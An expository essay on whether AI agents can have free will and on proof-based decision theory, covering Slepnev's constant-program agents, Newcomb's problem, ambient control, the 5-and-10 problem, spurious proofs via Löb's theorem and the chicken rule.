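To decide whether a system meets these conditions, List asks whether treating it as such an agent explains it better. The deterministic operations in its circuits don't settle this, because a description in terms of goals and beliefs may still leave several actions open. He notes that we often want to know why a self-driving car kept going rather than stopping, and an explanation in terms of choices can answer that. He doesn't think free will requires consciousness or is enough for moral responsibility.

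The philosopher Frank Martela examined two AI agents built on large language models and concluded that they met all three conditions for free will, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. Gholami and Hosseini-Sarvari (2026), in *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, reply that the conditions describe only functional autonomy, that free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals, and that developers could use List's view to blame their systems for harm. List can answer the point about blame, since he treats responsibility as a separate question.

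List's treatment of chess computers is harder to defend. McCarthy said that they have simple free will because they compare moves. List denies this because we can describe a chess computer equally well without mentioning choice, as a function that takes each position to the next. He adds that if an AI system were so complex that no such description was practical, we would have reason to say that it chooses. But whether a description is practical depends on who is explaining the system. A researcher with better tools might find one where others had failed, and it would be odd if the system then lost its free will when nothing about it had changed.

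List could say that a circuit-level description would miss something even if it were easy to use. In his example, one taxi driver takes him to Victoria Station and another takes him to King's Cross the next day. A complete physical account of both journeys might not reveal what they have in common, which is that each driver understood where List wanted to go and intended to take him there. This is a good reason to attribute beliefs and goals to the drivers, and perhaps to some AI systems.

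To explain why greedy John does A1, we have to mention that A2 would leave him with less money, so the explanation needs both options. Yet McCarthy's theory also implies that John will do A1. An explanation can therefore depend on an agent's having options even if the agent's own preferences settle which one it takes. This undercuts List's inference from the success of decision theory to agent-level indeterminism. An AI system that compares actions has alternatives in McCarthy's sense, but it has them in List's sense only if its beliefs and goals don't fix what it does.

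### Explaining possibility or explaining the belief

Much of the search account is about why we think we have alternatives. Yudkowsky asked readers to explain this without using words like "could" or "possible", and *Solution to the free will homework problem* is one group's answer. It describes an algorithm that answers "yes" to "Could I have eaten something different for breakfast?". The algorithm looks for a history that ends with a different breakfast and fits everything the person knows, apart from the fact that it didn't happen. It finds one easily because the person doesn't know exactly how their own decision procedure works. The group wasn't sure what the algorithm should do when people already know what they would choose, for example when they are asked whether they could have burned their money instead of spending it.

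An algorithm like this could answer "yes" whether or not the person really had an alternative. Blum and Blum (2022) defend a similar view of a robot in a deterministic world such as the Game of Life. They stress that computation takes time, so for a while the robot has not yet worked out what it will do. They hold that such a robot can't have free will as people usually understand it, but can rightly believe that it does.

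The search explains why an agent believes it can reach the bottom of the cliff. Under McCarthy's definition, that belief is true when some sequence of the agent's outputs would take it there. This is a fact about the agent's surroundings, and it would remain true even if the agent stopped searching before it considered the jump. Knowing what it can reach is useful to the agent, which might otherwise waste time trying to reach the nest.

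But this kind of possibility doesn't satisfy incompatibilists, who ask for an alternative that remains open with the past and the laws of nature exactly as they are. By design, McCarthy's method excludes whatever determines which signal the machine will send.

Disconnecting a wire leaves the program unchanged, so it shows what would happen if a different signal left this machine, but not what would happen if the code returned something else. The difference matters when a second machine runs the same code, because changing the first machine's signal would not change the second machine's output. Proof-based accounts of "could" deal with this by deriving what follows from the statement that the code returns a given output.

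## How an agent can control a program that takes no input

In Slepnev's 2010 model, an agent controls a program through deduction from its code instead of through an input. The model consists of two constant programs. `world()` calls `agent()` and returns a number that measures how well things turn out. `agent()` returns a whole number that stands for an action. The agent can read the source code of both programs, so it has complete information about itself and its surroundings. Its task is to make `world()` return as large a number as possible, and the same agent should be able to do this in many different worlds.

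This `agent()` is a different program from the one that compared a five-dollar bill with a ten, which we'll call the bill program.

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev writes Newcomb's problem as a world of this kind. In Python it looks like this:

```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

`agent()` returns 1 to take only the opaque box, `box2`, and 2 to take both boxes. The first call to `agent()` is the prediction, which determines whether `box2` holds the million. The second call is the choice.

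Slepnev's agent looks for proofs about `world()` because it can't find out what `world()` returns by running it. `world()` would call `agent()`, which would run `world()` again, and so on forever.

### Proofs that a machine can check

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that there must be a mechanical way to tell whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones, so a computer can check it line by line.

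The standard formal system for whole numbers is Peano arithmetic. It has axioms for zero, for the number after any given number, and for addition and multiplication. It also has the principle of induction: if something is true of 0, and is true of n + 1 whenever it is true of n, then it is true of every number. Logicians can code the text of a program, and each step in running it, as numbers, so that "`agent()` returns 1" becomes a statement of arithmetic.

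We can often prove facts about programs without running them. Suppose `f()` and `g()` would both take a million years to finish. We can still prove that `f() + g()` equals `g() + f()`, because the order of addition doesn't matter.

In these systems, "P implies Q" is false only if P is true and Q is false, so an implication with a false premise is always true. For example, "0 = 1 implies that 7 is even" is true. A system is inconsistent if it can prove both a statement and its negation, and it can then prove every statement, because anything follows from a contradiction. Kurt Gödel proved in his second incompleteness theorem that a consistent system with enough arithmetic in it can't prove its own consistency.

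### The search

Slepnev's agent goes through every proof up to some maximum length, looking for conclusions of the form "`agent()==A` implies `world()==U`". It then returns the A that goes with the largest U. In outline:

```
def agent():
    choice, best = 2, -infinity
    for each valid proof up to the maximum length:
        if it proves "agent()==A implies world()==U" and U > best:
            choice, best = A, U
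    return choice
```

This version takes both boxes if it finds no proof, so it leaves the $1,000 behind only if it has found a proof that led it to do so. The search needs the source code of `agent()` itself, which a programmer can supply with a standard technique called quining.

In Newcomb's problem the agent soon finds two proofs. Suppose that `agent()==1`. Then neither test for 2 succeeds, so `box2` holds $1,000,000 and `world()` adds nothing to it. Now suppose that `agent()==2`. Then `box2` is empty and `world()` adds $1,000. Neither proof uses anything about how `agent()` works. The agent has now proved:

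```
agent()==1 implies world()==1000000
agent()==2 implies world()==1000
```

It returns 1, and `world()` returns $1,000,000.

The search always ends, because there are finitely many proofs up to a given length, but it is far too slow to be practical. In an earlier post, *AI cooperation in practice*, Slepnev described two programs that search this way for a proof that they will both return the same value. He guessed that they would need a proof of length 10,000 or so. A reader estimated that a computer the size of the universe could only search up to a length of about 500. Slepnev agrees that the 2010 model is also impractical. He meant it to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of its own code can still consider actions it won't take.

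### Why the false premise does no harm

Since the agent returns 1, "`agent()==2`" is false, and given the code it is contradictory as well. "`agent()==2` implies `world()==1000`" is therefore true, but so is "`agent()==2` implies `world()==1000000000`". If the agent proved the second of these, it would take both boxes in pursuit of a billion dollars. Slepnev's argument that this won't happen runs as follows:

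1. Suppose the agent could derive a contradiction from "`agent()==2`".
2. A contradiction implies everything, so the agent could also prove that `agent()==2` implies `world()==1000000000`.
3. A billion is more than the million that follows from `agent()==1`, so the agent would return 2.
4. "`agent()==2`" would then be true, and a contradiction would follow from a true statement of arithmetic. Arithmetic would be inconsistent.

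Unless arithmetic is inconsistent, then, the agent can't derive a contradiction from the action it doesn't take. It also can't prove two different payoffs for that action, because `world()` returns only one number, so two payoffs would contradict each other. The agent has already derived from the code that taking both boxes pays $1,000, so it will never derive a different payoff for that action.

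The action the agent does take needs no such protection. "`agent()==1`" is true because the agent returns 1, so the conclusion that it gets the million is also true.

The argument assumes that the maximum proof length leaves room for the few extra steps needed to derive a payoff of a billion dollars from a contradiction. An agent that stops searching early is less safe, because it may act on a spurious proof about an action, which works only because the agent provably won't take that action.

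The agent can't work out within its search that it will return 1, even though it has both proofs and knows that it picks the larger payoff. To do so, it would have to rule out some other proof that returning 2 gives a larger payoff. We ruled that out by assuming that arithmetic is consistent, which the agent can't prove. It could instead trace its own search from beginning to end, but a proof that did this would be far longer than any proof the search covers.

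### A predictor with different code

In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov points out that the two calls to `agent()` in `world()` aren't inputs that the agent can set, though they look like inputs. We could replace each call with the whole text of `agent()`, and the result would be one long program in which nothing varies.

A reader of Slepnev's post suggested a simpler method. The agent could replace every call to `agent()` with 1 and run the result, do the same with 2, and pick whichever number gives more. In `world()` this works, and Slepnev conceded that his algorithm doesn't add much there. But Nesov has a second version of the problem:

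```
def world2():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

Here the predictor runs `agent2()`, which provably returns the same number as `agent()` but may have different code. If we replace only the call to `agent()` with 1 or 2, then 2 always yields $1,000 more than 1, whatever `agent2()` returns. An agent that reasons this way takes both boxes. `agent2()` therefore returns 2 as well, and the agent gets $1,000.

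Slepnev's agent can do better if it can prove that `agent2()==agent()`. As with `f() + g()`, it can do this without working out what either program returns. From `agent()==1` it infers that `agent2()==1`, and so that `box2` contains the million. It then derives the same two payoffs as before and takes one box.

Nesov's third version hands the agent's action to the world as a parameter:

```
def world3(action):
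    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if action == 2 else 0)
```

`world3(agent())` calculates exactly what `world2()` does. Its result depends on the agent's action through the parameter in the last line, and just as much through `agent2()`, where no parameter appears. Anyone who assumes the action matters only where the parameter appears will take both boxes. Nesov therefore advises us to plug the parameter in, ignore where it was, and work out every dependence from scratch. The world needn't contain the agent's own code, since it could instead contain two other programs that the agent can prove equivalent to itself.

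*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* describes a causal decision theorist for such worlds. This agent can run parts of the world's code, but it can't prove that two programs return the same number. When it can't finish running a program, it assigns probabilities to the result. It can never finish running a copy of itself under another name, because that leads to an infinite regress. So in `world2()`, where one of the two calls is to a renamed copy, the agent treats the prediction as independent of its action and takes both boxes. In the original `world()`, both calls are to `agent()` itself, so it counts both results as its own and takes only one box.

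The proof search works even when the two programs have different names, but only if there is a short enough proof that they agree. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, compare it with a method that draws a graph of the world and marks every place where the agent's algorithm occurs. Whoever draws the graph has to recognize the algorithm even if someone has rewritten it in another programming language or deliberately obscured it. With the proof search, nobody has to locate the agent beforehand, because locating it is part of proving anything about the payoff.

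### Settling what the agent can't infer

Nesov asks what a decision is for if the output is "already" determined. He answers that the code of `world2()` determines what it returns, but the agent can't necessarily infer it. The agent knows some truths and can derive others, but it may have to act before it derives the output of `world2()`.

Statements about its own decision are unusual. The agent normally can't infer whether "`agent()==1`" is true, but it settles the matter by returning 1 or 2. Once it has proved what follows from each answer, it also settles what `world2()` returns. Nesov calls the statement that licenses this step a moral argument, because an agent that has proved it is justified in acting:

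```
[agent()==1 implies world2()==1000000] and
[agent()==2 implies world2()==1000]
```

The agent's choice makes the premise of one of these implications true and the premise of the other false. Only the implication with the true premise establishes what `world2()` returns.

The step from a moral argument to an action has to be part of the agent's program, not one of its axioms. A reader of Slepnev's post proposed adding an axiom that if one action implies a larger payoff than another, the agent doesn't take the other. Given the moral argument above, the agent could then prove that it won't return 2. From that it could also prove that returning 2 implies a payoff of a billion dollars, because a false premise implies anything. The same axiom would then let it prove that it won't return 1. It has to return 1 or 2, so its axioms would be inconsistent. A program that returns 1 when it finds the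 moral argument doesn't have this problem.

Rule alpha in the consequence argument says that nobody has a choice about a truth of logic. It is a truth of logic that `world2()`, run exactly as written, returns $1,000,000, yet Nesov holds that the agent controls this result. If controlling something in Nesov's sense counts as having a choice about it, alpha is false. An incompatibilist will reply that it doesn't count, because the code could never have returned anything else.

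### Ambient control

Nesov calls this kind of control ambient control. The agent acts on the world through anything whose properties follow from statements about its decision, rather than from one particular place, and part of its task is to find those things. The idea grew out of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In UDT, the agent works out what follows from its decision procedure giving a certain output, wherever that procedure matters. Dai didn't specify how the agent works out these consequences. Slepnev's algorithm does it by searching for proofs.

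Soares and Fallenstein apply a close variant of the algorithm to a case of blackmail. The variant starts with the best outcome and searches for a policy that provably leads to it. If it finds none, it moves on to the next best outcome. In this case the agent is an AI system that trades stocks, and a researcher has a copy of its code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the system $150 million each unless the system pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the system would pay.

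The best outcome is to lose nothing. The agent can't prove that a policy of paying leads there, because the researcher would foresee the payment and release the virus. It can prove that a policy of refusing does, because the copy that the researcher studies would refuse as well. So it refuses, and nobody blackmails it. (Whether an agent really controls someone else's prediction, or merely matches it, is a matter of dispute.)

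Ambient control works only through what the agent returns. Slepnev allows that the reward in a world might instead depend on how long `agent()` ran or what its code looked like. Such a world could penalize his algorithm specifically, and no agent could do well in every world of that kind.

### What the agent values

An ordinary decision problem lists the possible actions, the outcome of each and how good each outcome would be. `world2()` contains no such list. It is a fixed definition of a single number, and the agent has to discover how that number depends on its action. According to *Controlling Constant Programs*, the agent therefore needs to value only the actual world, and the apparent values of outcomes that never happen come from the moral arguments.

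Nesov went on to call the fixed definition of utility the agent's preference. What matters about a preference is how it defines the number. Compare `world()` with this program:

```
def fixed_world():
    return 1000000
```

When Slepnev's agent takes one box, `world()` and `fixed_world()` return the same number. But in `fixed_world()` the agent can prove that $1,000,000 follows from either action, so it has nothing to control. In `world()` different payoffs follow from different actions. If only the returned number mattered, we couldn't say that the agent controls `world()` but not `fixed_world()`.

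The definition can also be any set of axioms that fixes how good things are, as long as the agent can prove what follows from its actions. A short wiki entry on *ambient decision theory* emphasizes how an agent can control which mathematical structure a fixed definition defines. For example, the definition of `world2()` stays the same throughout, but it mentions the agent, directly or through `agent2()`.

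### Whether this is only ignorance

The agent considers two actions because it can't yet prove which one it will take. A skeptic may say that its control is therefore only ignorance of its own output, and that the alternatives would vanish if it knew more.

Nesov partly agrees, writing under Slepnev's post that deciding depends on a "lack of logical transparency", meaning that the agent can't see everything its axioms imply. But ignorance isn't enough for control. Suppose a world pays a million dollars if some very distant digit of pi is even. The agent may be as uncertain about the digit as about its own action, but it can't prove that the digit would be even if it returned 1 and odd if it returned 2, and what it returns doesn't determine the digit. It does control the contents of the opaque box, because they follow from what it returns.

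More computing power doesn't necessarily remove an agent's ignorance of what it will do. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev gave the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop. A program that searches for a certain proof stops only if the proof exists, so the agent can find out whether a statement has a proof of any length. This let Slepnev drop the limit on proof length, which he disliked because it was arbitrary and had nothing to do with the world. The new agent still can't prove what it will do, because an added instruction, the chicken rule, makes it take any action that it proves it won't take. Slepnev described determinism as "just out of the formal system's reach".

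We, however, can prove that this agent takes one box if we assume that everything the formal system proves is true. Both actions are open relative to what the agent can prove, but only one is open relative to what we can prove. This is the planner's sense of openness, not the incompatibilist's. Slepnev agreed that his post could be read as a formal version of Yudkowsky's solution to the free will problem, but said he would much rather not discuss free will there.

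### What would have happened otherwise

Another reader of the 2010 post objected that Slepnev's argument shows the agent will get what it expects from the action it takes, but doesn't show, in any similar sense, that it would have got $1,000 if it had taken both boxes. Because the agent doesn't take both boxes, `agent()==2` is false, so "`agent()==2` implies `world()==1000`" is true, as is every other implication with that premise.

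The reader's example shows how this could matter. Suppose an agent relies on estimated probabilities because it can't find proofs, and it faces a simple world:

```
def world():
    return 1000 if agent() == 1 else 5
```

A malicious source tells an agent that "`agent()==1` implies `world()==1`" and "`agent()==2` implies `world()==5`" are each 99% likely. The agent returns 2 and gets 5, when it could have had 1,000. Both statements are true, the first because the agent didn't return 1 and so its premise is false. Checking the source's record for false statements would therefore never reveal that it had made the agent lose 995.

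So an agent can't be guided by just any true implication. Slepnev's agent does well because it can derive each payoff from the code of `world()` and can't prove rival payoffs for the action it won't take. This makes some progress on counterpossibles, which Lewis counts as all true. Slepnev's agent can choose between them because it can prove only a few of the true implications. But Slepnev later acknowledged that he couldn't say exactly how a "silly" counterfactual differs from a "serious" one.

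*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) handles unchosen actions differently, in a theory of agents that are part of the world they predict. When such an agent considers an action that has zero probability under its own policy, it concludes that it must be in a universe other than the actual one. It then uses its prior probabilities over universes to work out what would follow. This is like saying that if a program had returned a different output, its code would have been different. Slepnev's agent instead supposes that the same code returns a different number.

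### Counterfactuals about oneself

Slepnev says his method explains only counterfactuals about oneself, and that an agent that used it to reason about another agent would "fail miserably". The method also doesn't cover the rest of the world. When a reader asked whether it could make sense of "our universe could have a green sky", Slepnev answered that another method might do so someday. Another reader thought such proofs should supplement ordinary physical counterfactuals, not replace them. We know that doubling the temperature of an ideal gas in a sealed container would double its pressure, and we don't learn this by proving theorems about our own decisions.

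Soares and Fallenstein show how the method fails when an agent applies it to a program other than itself. Three policies, High, Medium and Low, lead to payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. The program returns Low whatever the payoffs are. It is easy to prove that the program doesn't return Medium, so "If it returns Medium, the payoff is 3" is also provable, and the search may pick Medium as the best policy available to the program even though High is better. They ask how complex a program has to be to count as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would qualify.

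The bill program has the same problem. We can easily prove that it returns "take the ten", so we can also prove that it would receive a thousand dollars if it returned "take the five". The bill program would still return "take the ten" despite that proof. Slepnev's agent is safe from such proofs about itself because it would act on them. If it proved that taking the five would bring a thousand dollars, it would take the five.

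## When an agent can prove what it will do

A proof that taking the five would bring a thousand dollars can't mislead Slepnev's agent, because the agent would then take the five, get only five dollars, and arithmetic would have proved something false. But a proof that taking the ten would bring nothing could mislead the agent into not taking it. "The agent takes the ten" would then be false, and since a false premise implies anything, it would be true that taking the ten implies getting nothing. The choice between the two bills becomes the five-and-ten problem when the agent can reason about itself in this way.

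The wiki entry *5-and-10* gives an informal version. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 supposes that it will take the $5. It knows that it always takes the larger amount, so if it takes the $5, then $5 must be more than $10. It concludes that it should take the $5. Few people would make this mistake, but a formal agent can reach the same result without getting the sizes of the bills wrong.

### A proof that the ten is worth nothing

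Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent and a universe that can read each other's code. In outline:

```
def universe():
    return 10 if agent() == 10 else 5

def agent():
    for each valid proof up to a very large maximum length:
        if it proves "agent()==5 implies universe()==x, and
                      agent()==10 implies universe()==y" and x > y:
            return 5
    return 10
```

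The agent takes the ten unless it can prove that the five is better. We would expect it to find no such proof, but if it searches for long enough, it always takes the five.

Let S be the statement "If the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". Suppose S has a proof within the search limit. The agent will find a proof that favors the five and take it. Both halves of S will then be true, the first because taking the five yields 5 and the second because the agent doesn't take the ten. So if S is provable, S is true.

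This doesn't yet give us a proof of S. The missing step is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take any statement P. If arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then arithmetic proves P itself. Writing □P for "P is provable", we have:

□(□P → P) → □P

(In the consequence argument the box meant logical necessity. Here it means that a proof exists in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic.)

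Arithmetic proves □P → P only for statements P that it also proves. This is surprising because we trust arithmetic's proofs, so we might expect it to prove □P → P for every P. To see why it doesn't, suppose that arithmetic proved □P → P but not P. We could then add "not P" as a new axiom without causing a contradiction. The enlarged system would prove that P is not provable in arithmetic. This is equivalent to saying that the enlarged system is consistent, because "not P" can contradict arithmetic only if arithmetic proves P. A consistent system would therefore have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows is impossible.

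We showed from the two programs alone that if S is provable, then S is true, and we can formalize that reasoning in arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, S is provable, so the agent finds a proof and takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, but the conclusion that taking the ten yields 0 holds only because the agent doesn't take the ten. Thinking longer won't correct the mistake, because the agent can't prove anything that contradicts S.

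*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces the case to a simpler one. You can drink a coffee, which is worth 1 to you, or do something disastrous, which is worth −100. You adopt the rule "If I can prove that I'll do the disastrous thing, I'll do it; otherwise I'll drink the coffee". A proof that you will do it would make you do it, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and you do it. This is obviously a bad rule, because a proof that you will do something is no reason to do it. The agent with the two bills follows much the same rule, although its code seems to be about which bill is worth more.

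### The order of the search

That agent isn't even-handed, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because it ignores any proof that favors the ten. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, considers an agent that finds a provable payoff for each action and then takes the action with the higher one. It has a halting oracle, so it can find out whether any given statement has a proof. Write A = 5 for "the agent takes the five" and U = 5 for "the universe pays 5". Under certain conditions, arithmetic proves each of these lines:

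1. A = 5 → U = 5. This follows from the universe's code.
2. □(A = 5 → U = 5), because line 1 has a proof.
3. (∗) The agent finds that proof.
4. □(A = 5) → □(A ≠ 10), because the agent takes only one bill.
5. □(A = 5) → □(A = 10 → U = 0), because a false premise implies anything.
6. (∗) □(A = 5) → the agent finds the proof that A = 10 → U = 0.
7. □(A = 5) → A = 5, because the agent compares 5 with 0.
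8. A = 5, by Löb's theorem.

The starred steps go from "there is a proof" to "the agent will find it", which requires knowing the order in which the agent searches. For line 6, the agent has to know that if "the ten pays 0" has a proof, it will find that proof before any proof that the ten pays something else. Otherwise it might find the correct payoff first and take the ten. The starred steps can't always be available, because then the agent could prove in the same way that it takes the ten, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

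An agent that tries short proofs first will take the ten here, because the correct payoffs are easy to prove. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too, and don't get much longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. If we replace the universe with a more complicated program that provably pays the same amounts, the shortest proof may be spurious.

Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, gave a complete example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), and credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing the problem first. His agent gets 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. A separate program gives the agent a proof, and the agent checks that the proof is valid and that it shows some action to be best. The separate program looks only for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that no other action yields more than 5. If it finds one, the agent performs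 action 1, which makes the proved statement true. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

Every proof the program supplies is valid. Its only fault, as Nesov observed in a comment, is that it chooses a spurious proof over the ordinary ones. He added that if the agent takes such a program seriously, "it can argue you into doing anything at all". This can happen without anyone intending it, since a programmer might reasonably have the search begin with actions whose payoffs look easy to prove. If the branch that pays 10 contains a long calculation, the proof that 10 is available gets longer, while the spurious proof can ignore that branch and stay short. If that branch paid 0 instead, the same spurious proof might lead the agent to the right action.

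*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, by Fallenstein, distinguishes agents that are at risk from those that are safe. A satisficer takes any action it can prove is good enough, such as one that pays at least 7. It is safe because it only needs a proof about what happens if it takes that action, and taking the action makes the premise true. An agent that compares actions is at risk because it also relies on a claim about an action it then rejects, which makes that claim's premise false. This is so even for an agent that only seeks to improve on a fallback option. Fallenstein calls such an agent a meliorizer, and it keeps to the fallback unless it can prove that another option is better. Demski and Garrabrant's agent is a meliorizer with the ten as its fallback.

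### The chicken rule

Nesov's remedy is to make the agent do whatever it proves it won't do. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* has this as the first of three steps:

1. If the formal system proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, find a provable payoff for every action.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

If the system proved that the agent won't take the ten, the agent would take it at step 1, and the system would have proved something false. So a system that proves only truths can't prove this. It also can't prove that the ten pays 0, because it can prove from the universe's code that the ten pays 10, and the two payoffs together would imply that the agent doesn't take the ten. The agent therefore finds only the correct payoffs at step 2 and takes the ten.

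Slepnev calls step 1 "playing chicken with the universe." If the formal system is sound, the agent never carries out step 1. The instruction is still useful, because its presence in the code changes what anyone can prove about the agent.

### Why every search should start at the top

Benson-Tilsen then worked out exactly when agents like his go wrong. In his model, the agent has a list of possible payoffs for each action. It goes down the list until it reaches a payoff that provably follows from the action, stores that payoff and moves on to the next action. At the end it takes the action with the highest stored payoff.

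For each action, the agent can store only the true payoff or the first one on the list. If it stored any other payoff, arithmetic would prove two different payoffs for the same action, and therefore that the agent doesn't take it. Every payoff would then provably follow from that action, so the agent would have stored the first one on the list instead.

Suppose the list for the ten starts with 0 and the list for the five starts with 5. If arithmetic proved that the agent won't take the ten, the agent would store 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and it wouldn't take the ten. By Löb's theorem, it doesn't take the ten. If the list for the ten starts with 10 instead, a proof that the agent won't take the ten would no longer make it value the ten below the five. Löb's theorem then doesn't apply, and the agent takes the ten.

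A designer who doesn't know which action is best has to make sure the agent can take whichever one it is. Suppose payoffs have no upper limit. If one action's list starts with the lowest number, and another action really pays more than that number, the agent will never take the action with the lowest start, however much it would pay. Benson-Tilsen concludes that the only search strategy that guarantees the best action is to start every list with a payoff at least as high as any possible one, using a symbol for infinity if necessary. This has the same effect as the chicken rule. If there were a proof in arithmetic that the agent won't take an action, that action would look infinitely good, and the agent would take some action it had proved it wouldn't take.

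If the agent proved that taking an action implies an exaggerated payoff, it would take the action. The implication would then have a true premise and a false conclusion, so the agent can't prove it unless arithmetic is unsound. If the agent proved an underestimate, it would avoid the action, which would make the premise false and the implication true. Slepnev's 2010 agent didn't need a separate chicken rule because it kept the largest payoff it found, so an underestimate never replaced a correct one.

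Benson-Tilsen doesn't find the chicken rule wholly satisfactory. The agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule, and the rule is hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. He describes his result as some small evidence that agents who know every consequence of their beliefs can't avoid crippling their self-knowledge, which is fair because he proved it for one design of agent with a halting oracle.

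Nesov at first thought the rule might solve an old problem about counterfactuals, because it forces the formal system to give a consistent account of what would follow from every action. He later found this less interesting, because one could get the same result by replacing the agent, everywhere in the world, with an equivalent program that the formal system can't analyze. But anyone who can find every copy of the agent has already worked out how the world depends on it.

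### Judging another program

Soares and Fallenstein use the same idea in their definition of proof-based UDT, which is meant to identify the best action for any program in any environment:

```
def udt(environment, program):
    for outcome in outcomes:            # best outcome first
        for action in actions:
            if arithmetic proves "program()==action implies
                                  environment()==outcome":
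                return action
    return actions[0]
```

In one example, two identical agents must each cooperate or defect. An agent gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Each agent first looks for a proof that some action earns it 3, and finds none because the two always act alike. It then tries 2, finds a proof that cooperating earns 2, and cooperates, without needing to be told that the other agent is a copy.

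The search does worse with the program that always returns "Low" when High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. Because that program provably doesn't return Medium, the search gives Medium as the best action if it tries Medium before High. If it tries High first, it gives the right answer, but only by luck.

The failure doesn't occur when `program` is the `udt` search itself. Suppose arithmetic proved that the search won't return Medium. Then it would also prove that returning Medium implies a payoff of 3, so the search would stop while looking for a way to get 3. It can't return Medium, because arithmetic would then have proved something false. So it returns another action that provably leads to 3, and because it takes that action, it gets 3. If there is no action that the search provably won't return, none of its proofs can depend on a false premise of that kind. In both cases the agent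 gets the best outcome it can prove is available.

The always-Low program has no such protection, because it returns "Low" whatever the search finds. This troubles Soares and Fallenstein, who doubt that logical implication is the right way to understand what would have happened. Even for an agent that judges only itself, the method needs a proof that some action leads to a good outcome, and there may be none if the environment is random or if other agents are searching for proofs about what this one will do.

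### True and provable, but still misleading

An implication can be true and still be a bad guide to action. The agent that got 5 when it could have had 1,000 relied on two true statements. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* concluded from that example that a source of such statements can be "100% truthful and evil", because making true statements isn't the same as making provable ones.

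Requiring a proof would have helped that agent, but the agent that got its proofs from a separate program shows that provability isn't enough either. A spurious proof is flawed because it relies on the agent not taking the action.

Readers of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* tried to turn this into a test. One suggested that an implication is "silly" if its shortest proof works by proving that the agent won't take the action. Slepnev answered that he could defeat the test by tampering with the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. The same reader also suggested trusting an implication if we can prove it without looking at the agent's code. This seems safe but is too strict, because an agent may need to study its own code to recognize a copy of itself written differently.

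A reader commenting on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* blamed the whole problem on using the logical "if" instead of the counterfactual "if", and didn't think it would be very hard to invent a formal system that avoids it. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes one. For each action, the agent considers a copy of itself that takes the action immediately, and evaluates how well that copy would do. This gives the right answer about the two bills. However, it evaluates a different program from the agent itself, and in Newcomb's problem it would be unclear whether the predictor had examined the copy or the original.

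### Actions with probability zero

An agent that uses probabilities runs into the same problem in another form. To evaluate taking the five, it needs the probability of each result given that it takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant show what happens if it is certain that it won't:

P(gets $5 | takes the five) = P(gets $5 and takes the five) / P(takes the five) = 0/0

The fraction has no value, so the agent can't compare the two bills. Standard probability theory makes this hard to avoid, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. An agent that knew its own code would therefore give a probability of zero to every action except the one it will take.

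One could adapt the chicken rule so that the agent immediately takes any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that, in one framework for assigning probabilities to statements of logic, this might give those actions only an infinitesimal probability, smaller than any ordinary positive number.

People often suggest that real agents are never quite certain what they will do, since their hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant reply that this makes the fraction well defined but not sensible. In their example, an agent nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because the damage would also make it do other harmful things. An agent that avoids the right path for this reason has learned nothing about the path itself.

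Rare errors cause a different problem when there are copies. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the prediction and the choice come from separate runs of the same program, each with a tiny, independent chance of error. If the program normally takes both boxes, a run that takes one by mistake would almost certainly find it empty. If the program normally takes one box, a run that takes both by mistake would almost certainly get $1,001,000. Two-boxing therefore looks $1,000 better in both cases, as it does under CDT. In the discussion of his 2012 example, cousin_it objected to using random errors for this reason. To avoid the problem, the errors would have to occur in all the copies at once, and arranging that amounts to telling the agent where its copies are.

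An agent could also try every action occasionally and learn from the results, a strategy called epsilon-exploration. This works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore. Even then, it learns only what happens when it acts out of character. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer may not foresee a single random theft, or may not think it worth punishing, but wouldn't hire someone who stole as a matter of policy.

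### Work on counterpossibles

Soares and Fallenstein wrote that they knew of no formal way to evaluate counterpossibles that was suitable for decision theory. They asked which laws of logic a program would break if it returned something other than what it does, and how this would affect other programs. They weren't sure that these questions have answers.

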